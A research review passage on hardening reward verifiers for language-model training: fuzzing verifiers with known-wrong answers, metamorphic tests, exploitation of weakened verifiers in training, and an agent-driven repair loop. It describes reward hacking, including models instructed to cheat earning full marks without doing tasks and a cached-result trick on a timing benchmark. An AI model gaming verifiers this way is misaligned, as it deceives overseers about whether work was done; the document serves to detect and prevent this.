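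### Running known bad answers against the verifier

Isomorphic perturbation testing checks a model's answers, whereas *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests the verifier itself, before any training, by running answers known to be wrong through it. This is a form of fuzzing, in which a program generates many awkward inputs to find faults. Ray wrote a faulty and a strict verifier for each of three kinds of task: arithmetic, JSON-formatted requests to software tools, and short Python functions. Averaged over ten runs, the faulty verifiers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong answers, respectively, and the strict ones accepted none.

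Ray also added the missing checks one at a time. These are the numbers of wrong answers that still passed:

| Task | Faulty verifier | After each added check |
|---|---|---|
| arithmetic | 100 of 120 | 28 after requiring a marked final answer; 28 after rejecting contradictory answers; 0 after requiring exact numbers |
| Python functions | 55 of 100 | 26 after requiring the function to return its result, not print it; 0 after adding hidden tests |
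| tool requests | 437 of 500 | 374 after checking the tool's name; 187 after checking the values; 0 after three checks on format |

Rejecting contradictory answers excluded nothing more, because the required marker had already excluded the wrong answers this check would catch. The check might matter on other answers, or if the tester added the checks in a different order.

A simple learning program that chose among fixed answer templates soon found the faults. With the faulty arithmetic verifier, it earned 97% of the possible reward while only 17% of its answers were correct. With the strict verifier, both figures were 91%. Ray planted the faults and trained no language model, so these results show that such faults are easy to exploit, but not how common they are in real verifiers.

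A test of a verifier, like a test of a specification, needs correct answers as well as wrong ones, because a verifier that rejects everything would get a perfect score on wrong answers alone. Two of Ray's three main sets, the tool requests and the Python functions, contain no correct answers. Ray saw this problem with jsonschema, an existing verifier, which accepted none of 80 bad requests only because it could not read any of them.

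Ray therefore recommends also reporting the share of all answers that the verifier accepts and the share it can read. On 100 arithmetic answers, of which 40 were correct, the library math-verify accepted all 40 and also 10 wrong ones. A stricter verifier based on SymPy, an algebra program, accepted the same 40 and no wrong ones, but it could read only 76 of the answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. The 10 wrong answers contained the right number but lacked the required marker, so a more lenient task would count them as correct. In a separate test on 20 Python programs, the strict verifier accepted only the 4 correct ones, while the faulty one accepted all 20.

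Metamorphic relations can supply the correct answers that such a test needs. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) rewrites answers known to be right without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop, and checks whether the verifier still accepts them. Four widely used verifiers for mathematical answers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers that they were designed to handle. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one verifier's failures.

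A verifier that accepts everything would pass this test, so Xin also makes changes that do alter the meaning, such as adding 1 to the answer. Three of the verifiers rejected all of these. The fourth allowed an error of one part in 10,000, so it rejected them when the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards. Neither half of the test needs human labels, since the way each variant is made determines the right verdict.

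### Whether such an audit predicts what training will do

Ray's audit ends before training starts. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) continued from that point in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They used rules that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role. A model had to explain each decision by citing the features behind it. Because the features have only 124,416 possible combinations, a program can determine which features matter and score every explanation exactly.

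The researchers then weakened this verifier in seven ways. One version gave credit when the cited features were enough to determine the decision, without checking for unnecessary ones, so citing every feature always passed. When the audit tested it on prepared pairs of explanations, this version scored the worse explanation higher about one time in five. In training, its reward reached 0.94 of a possible 1, while the exact score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Late in training, a typical explanation cited eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. Training on the exact score instead raised that score to 0.87.

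A version that checked only whether the model had written "allow" or "block" correctly failed in another way. Every answer soon earned full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect on the model. The audit's figures and a short trial run that measured how often the reward reached its maximum predicted the kind of failure, but not reliably how much damage it would do. The task is also unusual in having an exact score to compare with.

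### Repairing verifiers from the exploits that agents find

Fuzzing finds the faults that someone thought to generate examples of. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, used a language model to look for other faults. In the tasks they studied, a model acts as an agent, running commands on a computer, and a verifier then inspects the results. They audited 1,860 such tasks using models told to cheat, which earned full marks without doing the work on 409 (22%). *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which Zhong and others found 323 of 1,968 tasks exploitable.

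The repair method starts by moving the verifier to a separate computer environment, to which only the agent's expected output files are copied. A loop of up to 15 rounds follows. One agent reads the verifier's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, a second agent changes the verifier or the list of copied files to block the trick. The change takes effect only if it passes three tests meant to protect correct solutions:

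- A model reviews the change and rejects it if it weakens a check or alters what counts as completing the task.
- Every stored correct solution must still pass.
- A new agent, which has only the original instructions, must solve the task and pass.

The third test caught a mistake in the repair of a task to write an image-classification program. The repaired verifier had passed all 11 stored solutions, but it no longer copied a file that the new agent's program relied on. The next version restored the file and kept the new checks.

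For most tasks, a cheaper model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did the repairs, and stronger models then tested the results. The table shows what percentage of Claude Opus 5's attempts succeeded on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a test set for such agents.

| Verifier | Honest attempts | Cheating without seeing the verifier | Cheating with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
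| moved to a separate environment | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| after the repair loop | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |
| after the loop without the three tests | 71.2 | 7.5 | 57.5 |

The tests matter because honest attempts failed much more often without them, although the verifiers resisted cheating somewhat better (last row). Looking only at successful attacks would make the verifiers without tests seem the best of the four.

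Even in the version with the tests, an attacker that could see the code still succeeded at least once in three attempts on 72% of the tasks. A model in training would not normally see the code, but it would have far more than three attempts. Zeng and colleagues trained no model on the repaired verifiers. They also chose tasks that Luna could both solve and cheat on, so the percentages are not representative of this kind of task in general.

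One task was to write faster code for averaging a large table of numbers, and the verifier timed the code repeatedly on the same input. A cheating program computed the average once and then acted as a constant function, returning the stored result on all the other runs. The repaired verifier used a new input for each timed run. Like renaming the trains, this altered the task so that a stored answer was no longer correct. Claude Opus 5 later found a different way to cheat on the repaired task.

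### The cost of a property and of a reference solution

Renaming the trains adds little work, since the verifier runs each answer only once more and nobody has to supply another label or solution. The hard part is realizing that answers can exploit the names. The check excludes only answers that depend on names, and catching a different shortcut would require a different property.

The repair loop automates this search at an estimated average cost of $1.45 per task for Terminal Bench and $4.42 for the timed programs, excluding some smaller charges. It still uses one reference solution to decide which files to copy and others to test each repair. It needs these solutions only while the verifier is being built, so the cost does not rise with the number of answers checked later.

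Comparing answers with a reference solution excludes more wrong answers and doesn't require a list of possible shortcuts. In the train puzzles and the access rules, the reference takes no extra work because the researchers built each task from a known rule. In ordinary programming, someone has to write the reference, and if the strong check is slow or needs a person, checking each answer adds time or labor.

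Running the strong check on only some of the answers saves money. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tried this with LeetCode programming tasks, starting from a model that cheated in about a quarter of its training answers. Checking the groups with the fewest passing answers first removed the cheating with half as many strong checks. This order makes sense because GRPO compares each answer with its group's average. If one answer in a group of eight passes, it gets an advantage of 0.875, but if seven pass, each gets only 0.125.

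The saving depended on the reward given to answers identified as cheats. Suppose two answers out of eight pass and both are cheats. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the cheats have an advantage of +0.75 and the failures −0.25. Lowering the cheats' reward to 0 makes all eight equal, so the group has no effect on training and does nothing to reduce cheating. Lowering it to −1 gives the cheats −0.75 and the failures +0.25, which discourages cheating as strongly as the weak verifier would have encouraged it. When identified cheats received a reward of 0, checking the groups with the fewest passes did no better than checking groups at random.
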